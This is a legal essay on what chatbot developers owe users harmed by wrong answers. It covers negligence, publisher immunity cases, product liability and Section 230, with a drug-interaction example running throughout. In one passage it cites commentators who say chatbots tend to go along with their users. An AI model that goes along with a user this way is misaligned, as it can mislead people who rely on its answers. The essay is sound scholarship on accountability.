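# Reference work or advisor: what conversational AI owes the people who ask it questions

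## The question and the legal terms it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to produce a fitting reply. People ask them questions they would once have looked up or taken to a professional, such as whether a lease allows a subtenant or whether two medicines can safely be taken together. Lawyers disagree about what the developer (the company that trains and offers the chatbot) owes someone harmed by a wrong answer.

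The rules are clearer for older sources of answers. Courts require little of an encyclopedia's publisher, more of a pharmacist, and the most of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. A chatbot covers a broad range of subjects, like an encyclopedia, but it is also somewhat like an adviser because it replies to one person about that person's own situation. The dispute is over which of the older rules, if any, should apply to chatbots.

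### One question, four sources

A patient with COVID-19 who already takes verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, may want to know whether it is safe to add the antiviral Paxlovid. Paxlovid combines nirmatrelvir, which attacks the virus, with ritonavir, which keeps nirmatrelvir in the blood longer by blocking CYP3A, a group of enzymes that would otherwise break it down. The same enzymes break down verapamil, so blocking them makes verapamil build up as though the patient had taken a larger dose, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. The case report *Profound Synergistic Bradycardia* (2026) describes a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure in a patient who took Paxlovid with diltiazem, a drug related to verapamil, and two other heart medicines. The likely cause was this same build-up.

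Whether a patient can take Paxlovid with verapamil still depends on their dose, heart and kidneys, and on whether anyone can monitor their blood pressure during treatment. The official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), opens with a boxed warning about drug interactions and lists calcium channel blockers, verapamil's class, second among the drugs most often involved in serious reactions. But it does not forbid the combination. It recommends caution, monitoring and perhaps a lower dose of verapamil, and directs prescribers to weigh the risk against Paxlovid's benefit in preventing hospitalization and death. Patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, so someone frightened off by an exaggerated warning may miss the treatment.

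A drug encyclopedia contains the general fact and nothing about the reader, so a reader could blame its publisher only for a false or missing entry. A pharmacist has the patient's prescription record, and the patient could blame her for handing over the second drug without mentioning the first. A doctor knows, or can find out, why the patient takes verapamil and how well the patient's kidneys work, and may be at fault for failing to ask as well as for answering wrongly. A chatbot has whatever the asker typed, plus earlier conversations if the developer has given it a memory. The open question is what the asker could blame the developer for.

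Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan (2024), in *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication-related questions*, gave ChatGPT 39 questions from a drug information service and judged 10 of the responses satisfactory. According to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from the pharmacists' society ASHP, ChatGPT told the researchers that no interactions had been reported between Paxlovid and verapamil.

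That result is now out of date, and later models make different errors. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the September 2025 version of GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it for serious interactions only. It raised 726 alerts. Nearly half concerned combinations for which UpToDate, a standard commercial checker, showed no interaction, and the model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major. UpToDate may itself be wrong, and intensive-care patients are not typical chatbot users. Still, unnecessary warnings are errors too, and a duty that punished only missed dangers would push developers towards over-warning. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) reports that language models do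 well on common interactions but remain weak on rare ones and on guidance that appeared after their training.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite a 2026 poll in which roughly one in three American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. They concede that patients have long come to the clinic with advice from websites. But they think chatbots are new in that their replies fit the user's own prompt, tend to go along with the user, can be questioned further, and look to patients much like a physician's.

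### Negligence and its four elements

Such harms fall under tort law, the rules on compensating people for wrongful injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. Its central wrong is negligence, which is carelessly causing harm when one had a legal obligation to be careful. The standard example in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) is a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash.

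The injured person, the plaintiff, has to prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose the patient reads in a chatbot's answer that the two drugs are safe together, takes both, faints and breaks a hip. The broken hip is the damage. To prove causation, the patient must show that the fall would not have happened without the answer, which is hard if the patient would have taken both drugs anyway. The patient must also show that the link between the answer and the fall is direct enough, which usually means that the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm. Breach means falling short of the care owed. A plaintiff might argue that the developer had measured its model's errors on drug interactions and released it without doing anything about them.

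The remaining term is duty, the legal obligation to take care towards a particular person. It also sets how much care is owed. A motorist owes other people on the road reasonable care, while a doctor must meet the standard that prevails in the medical profession. Courts are also less willing to compensate purely financial loss than bodily injury, so someone who loses money because of a careless answer about shares starts with a weaker claim than someone injured by a careless answer about verapamil.

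### Why duty comes first

A defendant who owed no duty wins even if everything else goes against him. Open Casebook's *Duty*, a collection of cases for law students, describes a hypothetical defendant who concedes that he behaved unreasonably but adds, "You still don't have a case." This argument is powerful partly because duty is a question for the judge, who can dismiss the claim before the parties have gathered much evidence and before any jury sits. In a chatbot case, the judge could dismiss the claim before anyone outside the company has seen how it tested the model.

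In the English case *Le Lievre v Gould* (1893), a surveyor carelessly certified that building work had reached certain stages, and lenders who had no contract with him advanced money in reliance on his certificates. The lenders sued him and lost. Lord Esher said that a man may be "as negligent as he pleases" towards people to whom he owes no duty, and Bowen LJ added that the law does not treat what a man writes on paper like a gun. English judges have since become much more willing to impose liability for careless words, but a negligence claim still requires a duty of care.

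The limit on who can sue for negligence can be harsh even when the negligence is gross and the injury physical. In July 1977 a power failure left most of New York City dark for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, had no running water because an electric pump supplied his apartment. On the second day he set out for the basement to get water and fell on the unlit stairs. An earlier jury had already found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent over the blackout, but New York's highest court dismissed his claim against it in 1985. Strauss had a contract with the utility for his own apartment, but the contract for the stairs was his landlord's. The majority feared that if liability extended beyond the contract, it would have no rational limit. Judge Meyer, dissenting, objected that this reasoning reduces a company's liability as the number of people it injures grows. He wanted Con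 Edison to prove that liability would cripple it before the court excused it.

A chatbot developer with millions of users could make Con Edison's argument and would face Judge Meyer's reply. The majority's limit on liability would not protect the developer against everyone, because a user who has accepted its terms looks more like Con Edison's customer than like Strauss. Other people, such as an elderly father whose daughter asked the question for him, would be in Strauss's position.

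### How a duty arises

CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts textbook, explains that older common law (law made by judges) rarely recognised a duty without some particular relationship between the parties. The current view, set out in the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others must normally take reasonable care.

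The law generally doesn't hold people liable for failing to help. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) give the standard contrast: a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who leaves the pedestrian lying there is not. Two exceptions to this rule matter for chatbots.

One exception is the special relationship, which is close enough that one party may rely on the other's protection or on what the other says. A shop must help a customer who collapses in its aisle, though the other shoppers need not. The other exception is the undertaking. Someone who takes on a task, even as a favour, may have to do it carefully. A neighbour has no duty to mind a child, but once she has agreed to and the parents have left, she must watch the child properly.

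Judge Cardozo set the limits of undertaking in *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), where a warehouse burned down because a water company had not kept up the pressure at the city's hydrants. He asked whether the defendant had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had only declined to do good. A surgeon who operates for free is liable if he forgets to sterilize his instruments, Cardozo wrote, but the water company had merely withheld a benefit.

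A chatbot can fall on either side of that line. If it tells the patient that Paxlovid and verapamil do not interact, its statement leads the patient to take both. But the patient might ask only whether to take Paxlovid with food, having mentioned verapamil in a conversation last month. A correct answer about food that leaves out the warning might count as withholding a benefit. It might also count as doing a task badly, if the developer offers memory so that answers will take account of what the user has already said. Cardozo's test does not settle which it is, and much of the disagreement about personalized answers (answers shaped by facts about the person asking) stems from this question.

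A more specific rule, negligent misrepresentation, covers false statements. It applies when someone carelessly gives false information to a person entitled to rely on it, as when a mechanic says a car's brakes are fine without checking them and the owner then crashes. In *Garcia v. Superior Court (State of California)* (1990), the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to bodily harm. A parole officer knew that a convicted murderer had threatened to kill his former partner, Grace Morales, but told her that the man would not come looking for her. The man then kidnapped and killed her.

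The court held that the officer had no obligation to volunteer anything, but that "the absence of a duty to speak does not entitle one to speak falsely." Because he had spoken, her children did not need to show a special relationship. Where the risk is physical, a speaker's duty can cover information given for free, and he can breach it by failing to check the facts or by how he passes them on. A chatbot that states a guess with complete confidence could breach it in both ways.

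The children's complaint was still defective because it did not allege that Morales, who was plainly afraid of the man, had believed the officer. The court let them amend it. This wrong requires actual and reasonable reliance on the statement, so how far it is reasonable to believe a chatbot is a legal question as well as a psychological one.

English law reached a similar position on financial advice in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a case about a bank's careless credit reference. The case summary *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* reproduces a passage that describes the duty as a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", either for a whole relationship, such as a solicitor's with a client, or for one transaction.

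A fiduciary owes the strictest of these duties and is legally bound to put another person's interests before their own. For example, a trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not sell the child's house cheaply to himself. This duty of loyalty goes further than a duty of care. If an accurate answer steered the patient towards a drug because the drug's maker had paid the developer, it could satisfy a duty of care and still be disloyal.

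Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. If a defect in a new toaster starts a fire that injures someone, the commercial seller owes compensation however careful it was. The plaintiff must prove that the toaster was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. One common justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

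### What the law requires, what it should require, and what is right

Developers' legal duties are still largely undecided. Wong, writing in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, finds only one decision directly on point, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded a customer about 650 Canadian dollars over an airline chatbot's false statement. The tribunal held that the airline owed a duty of care but cited no authority for it. Wong thinks the UK Supreme Court's recent six-step test for new duties also supports a duty of care for chatbot providers generally, and that the hardest step is deciding what a company makes itself answerable for by marketing an "intelligent assistant". Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled in the United States whether product liability, negligence or some other theory will govern advice given directly to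 patients.

What the law requires and what it should require are separate questions, but with so little precedent, a judge can hardly answer the first without a view on the second. Judge Meyer's dissent in the blackout case quotes the legal scholars Prosser and Keeton, who call duty a shorthand for a conclusion about policy. It also lists the factors that California's courts weigh, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct is connected to the injury, how much the duty would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available. A court may therefore have to consider arguments about what developers ought to owe.

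Moral blame is on the same list, but moral and legal duty can differ greatly. In *Union Pacific Railway v. Cappier* (1903), a freight car struck a man crossing the tracks, through no fault of the crew, and severed an arm and a leg. By his mother's account, the crew called no surgeon and let him bleed to death. Kansas's highest court held that the railway had broken no legal duty, though most people would say the crew did something wrong. A toaster maker who took every precaution, on the other hand, may have to pay damages without deserving any blame. So a developer that knows its chatbot misses a dangerous interaction, and could cheaply correct the error, may be morally bound to do so even if no court would hold it liable.

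There are five competing views of what legal duty a chatbot's developer should owe the people who ask it questions. On the publisher view, the chatbot's answer is published information, and the developer owes the asker no more than an encyclopedia's publisher owes a reader. On the product view, the chatbot is a manufactured product, and the developer is liable for its defects as other manufacturers are for theirs. On the pharmacist view, the developer should warn of a specific danger that the asker's own facts reveal, without taking over the doctor's judgment. The professional-adviser view goes further and holds a personalized answer to the standard of a competent doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. On the fiduciary view, the developer also owes the asker loyalty and may not let its own commercial interests shape the answer at the asker's expense. Some of these views are compatible. For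 example, a developer could have a pharmacist's duty to warn and also be liable for a defective product.

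## Why publishers and encyclopedias owe their readers little

American publishers generally owe their readers no duty to check that what they print is true, even when a reader trusts a book and is gravely injured as a result. The leading case, the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), concerned an encyclopedia.

### The mushroom encyclopedia

*The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was a reference guide to where mushrooms grow and how to collect and cook them. Two British authors wrote it for a British publisher. The American firm G.P. Putnam's Sons bought finished copies and sold them in the United States without writing or editing any of the text. Putnam bought 10,000 copies and put its own label on them, according to *Liability for Defective Content*, an article for software testers (Kaner, 1996). The flyleaf promised that readers could identify particular mushrooms "at a glance".

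In 1988 two enthusiasts went picking mushrooms and relied on the book to tell them which were safe. They cooked and ate what they found, which according to Kaner included the death cap. Both needed liver transplants, and their medical bills came to about $400,000. They sued Putnam, alleging that the book gave wrong and misleading information about how to recognise the deadliest species. The trial court ruled for Putnam without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, agreed.

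The plaintiffs sued for products liability, breach of warranty, negligence, negligent misrepresentation and false representation. Products liability was the most ambitious claim, because it would not have required them to prove that Putnam had been careless. The court answered that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. Strict liability suits tyres and insecticides because their makers can best bear the cost of accidents. The court thought that applying it to words would harm society much more, since people might stop writing about anything that could hurt a reader. It repeated a New York judge's question about who would then write on how to cut trees or keep bees.

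The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule that would cover only books that teach dangerous physical activities. The court rejected this too, because it saw no workable line that would include "How To Exercise Properly" and exclude "How To Live A Good Life". It also rejected a comparison with aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products.

The false-representation claim relied on another form of strict liability, for misdescribing goods, and failed for the same reason. The court addressed the warranty claim only by citing an earlier case about a cookbook. It thought that the negligent misrepresentation claim could not succeed unless a publisher guarantees its author's facts. The remaining claim was negligence, which required a duty, and the plaintiffs said Putnam had a duty to investigate the book's accuracy. The court held that nothing in a publisher's role implies such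 a duty. It added that other courts had uniformly refused to impose one, and that the values behind the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, weighed against creating one.

The plaintiffs argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning, and they proposed two. The first would have told readers that the information was incomplete and that they should not fully rely on it. The court refused to require it because a publisher could not know which books needed such a warning without studying their facts, and the court would not bring back the duty it had just rejected "by renaming it a 'mere' warning label." The second would have said only that Putnam had not checked the text. The court called that unnecessary because no publisher is a guarantor of its books' accuracy.

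This last answer seems to be the weakest step in the decision. Putnam could have printed a one-line notice that nobody there had checked the book, without investigating anything. Publishers have no duty to check, so Putnam could leave the text unread, but that does not explain why a forager would know it had done so, especially after reading the flyleaf.

### How far the rule reaches

Courts have applied the same rule to books that readers consult for much more serious purposes than foraging. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), in the federal district court in Maryland, a nursing student consulted a nursing textbook and treated her own constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema, which injured her. She argued that the publisher's editors had done enough work on the book to count as its co-authors. They had suggested expanding some subjects and reorganising some sections, but none had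 worked on the passage on constipation or checked it for accuracy. The court therefore held that Lippincott had not taken responsibility for that passage and owed her no duty.

Under that reasoning, a publisher that checked the passage might have been worse off in court than one that left it alone. But the publisher in *Smith v. Linn* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 1989) was much more involved and still won. Lyle Stuart, the publisher, had lost weight on Dr Robert Linn's liquid protein diet, proposed that Linn write a book about it, and asked a leading nutrition researcher at Harvard to review the proofs. The two sides disputed whether Stuart had made the changes the researcher wanted. Patricia Smith followed the diet under her own doctor's care, lost more than 100 pounds and died of heart failure. Her husband compared the book to the leaflet in a box of medicine. The court rejected the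 comparison because a manufacturer's instructions differ from a book that sets out a writer's theory, and it held that the First Amendment protected the publisher.

In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), Florida's District Court of Appeal considered whether a bookshop was liable for selling a tropical cookbook that did not warn readers that raw dasheen root is poisonous. Ingrid Cardozo ate a small raw slice while preparing the root from one of the book's recipes. Her mouth and throat burned at once, and she had stomach cramps for days. The law implies a warranty when a merchant sells goods, but the court held that a bookshop's warranty covers the printing and binding, not the recipes, because no bookseller could evaluate the contents of everything on its shelves. The court did not decide whether the author or publisher might be liable.

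In *Demuth Development Corp. v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1977), a company that sold a vaporizer sued Merck for four million dollars over an entry in Merck's encyclopedia of chemicals and drugs. According to the Ohio Supreme Court's account in *Gutter v. Dow Jones, Inc.* (1986), the encyclopedia had a circulation of 276,500 and allegedly described a chemical used in the vaporizer as poisonous when it was harmless. Demuth said it had lost customers. The federal court in New York dismissed the claim.

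A patient who relied on a printed drug guide that omitted the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil would therefore probably lose a lawsuit against its publisher. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit listed an earlier decision that the publisher of the *Physician's Desk Reference*, a well-known drug handbook, was not liable for a missing drug warning. The court in that earlier case, however, had reasoned oddly, likening the handbook to published advertising and distinguishing it from a reference work.

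### Free speech and unlimited liability

One reason for the rule is the worry that people who fear lawsuits will also hold back true and useful speech, which American courts call a chilling effect. The other is a worry about how many people might sue.

The classic statement of this second worry is in the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931). A firm of accountants had certified a company's balance sheet, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Cardozo, who had also decided the case of the dry hydrants, would not let the lender sue for negligence. He feared that accountants would otherwise face liability of an indeterminate amount to an indeterminate class. The judge in *Demuth* took a similar view of encyclopedias, quoting the legal scholar Prosser on a defendant crushed "because of a momentary lapse from proper care".

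The Ohio Supreme Court used both reasons in *Gutter*. A *Wall Street Journal* reader had relied on a mistaken article to buy bonds and lost money. Under the Restatement, someone who carelessly supplies false business information is liable for financial loss only to the person or limited group he means to guide. A newspaper's readers are not a limited group. The Restatement gives the example of a newspaper that carelessly recommends a worthless dandruff cure and is not liable to a reader who buys it. The court also doubted that an investor could ever justifiably rely on a news report without checking with a broker or another source.

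The fear of unlimited liability is much more convincing for lost money than for poisoning. One false report about a bond can cost thousands of investors money in one morning, while a wrong description of the death cap mushroom harms only people who eat one. A maker of car brakes also can't know in advance how many people its product might injure, and the law does not excuse it for that reason. The Restatement also has a separate rule for careless information that causes bodily harm, as in the parole officer's case, and that rule has no limited-group requirement. The Pennsylvania court in *Smith v. Linn* declined to apply it to publishers, but only because it saw no sign that the drafters had meant to include them.

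Some courts have nevertheless applied this reasoning to physical injuries. Kaner describes *Alm v. Van Nostrand Reinhold* (1985), in which a tool shattered and injured a man who said he had made it by following a how-to book's instructions. Kaner notes that the Illinois court worried more about how many people could sue than about free speech. *Winter* does not rely on the number of possible plaintiffs, so that decision depends on its free-speech argument.

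### What the rule leaves open

Putnam and Lippincott published books that other people had written. In *Alm*, the claim against the publisher failed while the claim against the author went ahead. *Jones* described an author's liability as "not firmly defined" and said that it depends on the kind of publication, its audience and how foreseeable the harm was. The court added that a publisher is responsible for authors it employs. An encyclopedia written by its publisher's staff might therefore fall outside the rule, although authors may have good defences too.

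A publisher can also take on a duty by making a promise. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit made an exception for cases of "a special undertaking or responsibility" and gave as its example the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hearst published *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which awarded a "Consumers' Guaranty Seal" to products it advertised. It told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". The plaintiff said she bought a pair of shoes because of the seal, wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was severely injured.

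She also alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court held that if this was true, Hearst had broken a duty of ordinary care. It had taken money for the seal, lent its reputation to the shoes and implied that it had examined them with some expertise. Its offer of a replacement or refund did not cap what it might owe for an injury. But the court rejected strict liability, because Hearst had at most claimed to test samples and should not have to pay for a single pair with a manufacturing defect.

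The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Hanberry*, reasoning that Hearst had examined the product, although Hanberry's complaint said that Hearst might not have. Hearst's duty came from its claim to have checked the product. *Hanberry* also decided only that the case could proceed, and the exception has stayed narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

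### The horseradish case

European law reaches a similar result on strict liability through different reasoning. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish and leave it on for two to five hours, when he should have written minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It reasoned that the advice was a service, that the paper was only its medium, and that the EU's 1985 product liability directive did not cover services.

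Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, approves of the decision and thinks it extends to books and journals, whether or not the publisher had editorial control. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, reports the opposing argument that readers buy a newspaper for its contents and not for the paper, so a recipe with a harmful dose of an ingredient should have the same legal consequences as a ready meal containing that dose.

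The European approach differs from *Winter* because the Court of Justice left national courts free to impose liability for fault. According to the Mondaq commentary, the Austrian trial court dismissed the reader's claim because it found no negligence by the newspaper, which had argued that it relied on an established expert who had written several books. The court therefore considered how the newspaper had behaved, while Putnam's behaviour did not matter in the mushroom pickers' case.

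### Does free speech protect an error nobody wants?

Readers don't want a wrong description of a death cap, and its author would gladly have corrected it. The public would have lost no idea or theory if the description had never been published, so the error itself doesn't seem to deserve protection.

Defenders of the rule reply that it protects the accurate writing around the error. Tone (2026) argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that speakers who fear ruinous damages avoid whole subjects, and that practical information deserves as much protection as political debate. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, also points out that even failed lawsuits burden defendants. This is a good argument for deciding whether the publisher owed the reader a duty before the publisher has paid for a trial.

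Tone's further claim that people are generally well placed to weigh ideas and disregard them is less convincing for encyclopedias than for theories of how to live. A forager consults an encyclopedia because she cannot tell the mushrooms apart, so she is poorly placed to judge whether the entry is right.

How much speech a duty would chill also depends on what the duty requires. A duty to verify every fact in every book would probably drive small publishers away from hazardous subjects, but having a competent person check the lethal species in a foraging guide would cost far less. When the Ninth Circuit objected that it could not draw a line between kinds of how-to book, it was objecting to strict liability. In negligence cases, courts routinely draw such lines by comparing the danger with the cost of the precaution.

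Libel law already works in roughly this way. The Florida court in the cookbook case noted that the Constitution bars holding a publisher liable for defamation without fault. Liability with fault remains possible, so a private person whom a newspaper carelessly defames can often recover damages, while a reader carelessly told that a poisonous mushroom is safe cannot. The comparison is imperfect, because a libel usually has one identifiable victim, and because a federal court quoted in *Gutter* thought that even a careless false news story should go unpunished unless the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about its truth.

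The free-speech argument is weakest where the publisher already knows about the error, because correcting it requires no investigation and so raises no fear of having to check everything. *Cardozo v. True* expressly left open whether a bookseller who knew that a recipe was poisonous would be liable, and the general rule quoted in *Gutter* does not protect a newspaper that wilfully circulates a report it knows to be false.

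## The case for treating chatbot answers as published information

A developer that wants an encyclopedia publisher's protection has to explain why a reply to one person should count as a publication. Its best answer is that judges in two earlier cases rejected customers' arguments that interactive or customized information carried a higher duty than print.

### A news service at three dollars a minute

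The plaintiff in *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987) was a law student who invested in securities and subscribed to Dow Jones News/Retrieval, an early online service. For $3 a minute, its more than 200,000 subscribers could connect to Dow Jones's computer by modem and type in requests, and the computer searched for matching reports. Dow Jones advertised the news as "timely" and "accurate". Daniel lost money by relying on the prices in a report from Calgary about the restructuring of Husky Oil, a Canadian company. The report did not say that the prices were in Canadian dollars.

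Daniel sued Dow Jones for negligent misstatement. New York allowed that claim only where there was a special relationship, and Daniel argued that his contract had created one. Judge Friedman dismissed the case. A New York court had held in 1921 that Dow Jones was not liable to someone who saw a false item on its news ticker in a stockbroker's office, and Friedman thought that a subscriber at a screen was no different from a person who buys a newspaper. Thousands of others had bought the same reports, and a special relationship had to be closer than that of an ordinary buyer and seller. Friedman also thought that new technology did not justify a new rule "if the substance of a transaction has not changed". He held, too, that the First Amendment bars liability for news that is merely careless and untrue, unless it defames someone.

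*Daniel* is an obstacle for a chatbot user who argues that a monthly subscription, or simply the program's response to requests, creates a duty. Dow Jones's claim to be accurate did not help Daniel either, although Hearst's claim to have tested the products it advertised had helped the woman who slipped in her new shoes. But Dow Jones's computer only retrieved existing reports, and everyone who asked for the Husky Oil item read the same words. A chatbot both selects and composes its text, so a user can argue that the substance of the transaction has changed.

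### Walking directions along a highway

*Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a Utah trial court case, is a closer analogy to a chatbot because the information was produced in response to a user's request. Lauren Rosenberg asked Google Maps for a walking route. It directed her along State Route 224, a rural highway with heavy traffic and no sidewalks, and Patrick Harwood's car hit her as she crossed. She sued both Harwood and Google, alleging that Google's directions were negligent and that it should have warned her of the danger.

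Utah's courts weigh several factors to decide whether a duty exists, and the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects "Negligent Directions" Claim Against Google* shows how the judge applied them. The first was the relationship between the parties. Rosenberg had alleged neither a contract nor a special relationship with Google, and the judge noted that courts regularly find no duty when someone publishes information to the general public. The second factor, foreseeability, favoured Rosenberg, since Google could foresee that a walker might get hurt on a dangerous road. The third, the likelihood of injury, favoured Google, because nothing in her complaint suggested that this route was more dangerous than any other, and pedestrians who look before they cross seldom get hit.

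The last factor was public policy, which the judge thought weighed heavily against a duty. Rosenberg had argued that Google was not a publisher because it gave her "one-on-one information" that it had not published to anyone else. The judge replied that this ignored modern technology, since anyone who entered the same two points would get the same route and could pass it on to others. Google therefore kept a publisher's protection even though its results were customized.

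Once Google counted as a publisher, the familiar worries were that it might face claims from an unlimited number of people and would have to investigate every stretch of every route. Rosenberg suggested that Google need only warn of dangers it knew of or should have known of. According to Balasubramani's *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*, the court answered that Google would then have to look into drunk drivers, wildlife, broken pavements and poor lighting, some of which are dangerous only at certain times of day.

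The judge summed up the policy argument with the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. It requires a precaution when the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Here the burden was heavy, the service was very useful to the public, and the chance of injury was small.

Balasubramani thought a company selling satellite navigation might fare worse than Google, because it charges its customers and arguably deals with them one to one. *Daniel* suggests the fee alone would make little difference. But trial judges made both decisions, so other courts will follow them only as far as they find the reasoning persuasive.

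### Would anyone else get the same answer?

The Utah judge's reply to the one-on-one argument depends on the fact that the same map request produces the same route. But two people who ask a chatbot the same question can get different wording, and sometimes different advice. This happens because a language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the system usually picks at random among the likelier ones.

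Different wording alone should not matter much. If every answer includes the warning that Paxlovid can make verapamil build up in the body, the chatbot has in effect published one fact in many paraphrases. Giving the warning to one patient but not the next matters more, because then there is no single published answer that either could have looked up.

Memory and long conversations weaken the argument more. A patient who mentioned verapamil last month and asks about Paxlovid today may get an answer that draws on facts nobody else has typed. The developer could reply that anyone with the same stored history, conversation and random draws would get the same answer, but a consistent doctor would also give the same advice to any patient with the same history, and a consultation isn't considered a publication. The judge's test makes sense only for requests that strangers might also make, such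 as asking for the route between two places.

Public access also helps people find mistakes. Any other walker could have looked up Rosenberg's route and complained about it. Often the only person who sees a mistake in a private answer is the person who asked, and she asked because she did not know the answer.

The reply therefore fails for personalized answers but holds for a great many others. Thousands of people presumably ask whether two named drugs interact without revealing anything else about themselves. If the answers they get agree in substance, *Rosenberg* applies to those answers almost as well as it does to a map.

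The judge's view of how likely an injury was applies less easily to a chatbot's answer about drug interactions. Rosenberg could see the traffic, and Utah law required her to look out for it and give way. The judge worried that a duty on Google would weaken the duty on pedestrians. A patient cannot see one drug slowing the breakdown of another and has no similar duty to look out for it.

The policy reasons apply better to chatbots. A chatbot's usefulness to the public does not depend on whether its answers are private. Checking those answers would be an even heavier burden than Google's, because they don't exist until users ask for them. A duty to verify each one in advance would shut the service down. But the size of the burden depends on the duty the plaintiff proposes, and the judge rejected very broad ones. Testing a model on the most dangerous drug combinations before release is a much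 smaller task than inspecting every road in the country at every hour.

The worry about unlimited users only partly applies to chatbots. Judge Friedman relied on the Restatement's limited-group rule for financial loss, which excludes newspaper readers. But a chatbot's answer is meant to guide the particular user who asked, and she often has an account in her own name. The remaining worry is the total bill, since one flaw in a model can give thousands of people the same bad advice. Con Edison made the same argument, and Judge Meyer's reply to it applies here too.

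A pending case may test these arguments. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He asked the questions himself and claims a bodily injury, so the argument about investors' losses would not decide his case.

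### Who wrote the answer?

Putnam neither wrote nor edited *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, but a developer's own system composes the chatbot's answer. Rosenberg raised the same point about Google, arguing that it was the author of her directions and that authors might have less protection than publishers. The judge replied in a footnote that many of the policy reasons for protecting publishers apply equally to authors, and that courts have declined to hold authors liable too, citing a 1997 Colorado appeals decision.

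The footnote is right that authors can also be frightened into silence and may have as many readers as a publisher. But part of the reasoning in *Winter* was that a publisher should not have to guarantee somebody else's facts, and that reasoning does not apply to an author. The law on authors is also less settled than the footnote implies, as the how-to book and nursing textbook cases showed.

It is also unclear whether a developer is an author. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* notes that the user started the exchange but did not write the output, the developer built the model but did not generate the particular response, and the model is not a legal person. In *Libel by Chatbot*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, finds the question less difficult. He points out that people at the company chose the training data, wrote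 the algorithm and adjusted the model with feedback, and he compares them to a news organization that hires reporters and gives them guidelines.

The developer has control comparable to an editor's but knows less about what goes out. An editor can read a reporter's story before printing it, while nobody at the developer reads an answer before the patient does. In that respect the developer resembles Putnam, which had not checked its book. But the developer chose to build a service that sends out answers unread, and no outside expert has vouched for them.

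The authorship gap matters most when an injured person looks for someone to sue. When *Winter* protected Putnam, the mushroom pickers could still try to sue the two British authors. If the same rule protected a chatbot's developer, the patient would usually have no author left to sue. This seems a strong reason not to extend the rule to chatbots automatically, even for answers anyone could have obtained.

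### Section 230

American developers might also try a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Unlike the publisher rule, Section 230 can defeat a claim even where state law would impose liability.

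Most commentators think Section 230 does not cover text that a chatbot generates. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a developer that is partly responsible for an answer cannot say that it came from someone else. Browning adds that courts deny protection to a service that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot does that when it builds a false accusation from sources that contain none. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect chatbot companies, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes him as saying that AI produces content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing,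 or digesting" what others wrote.

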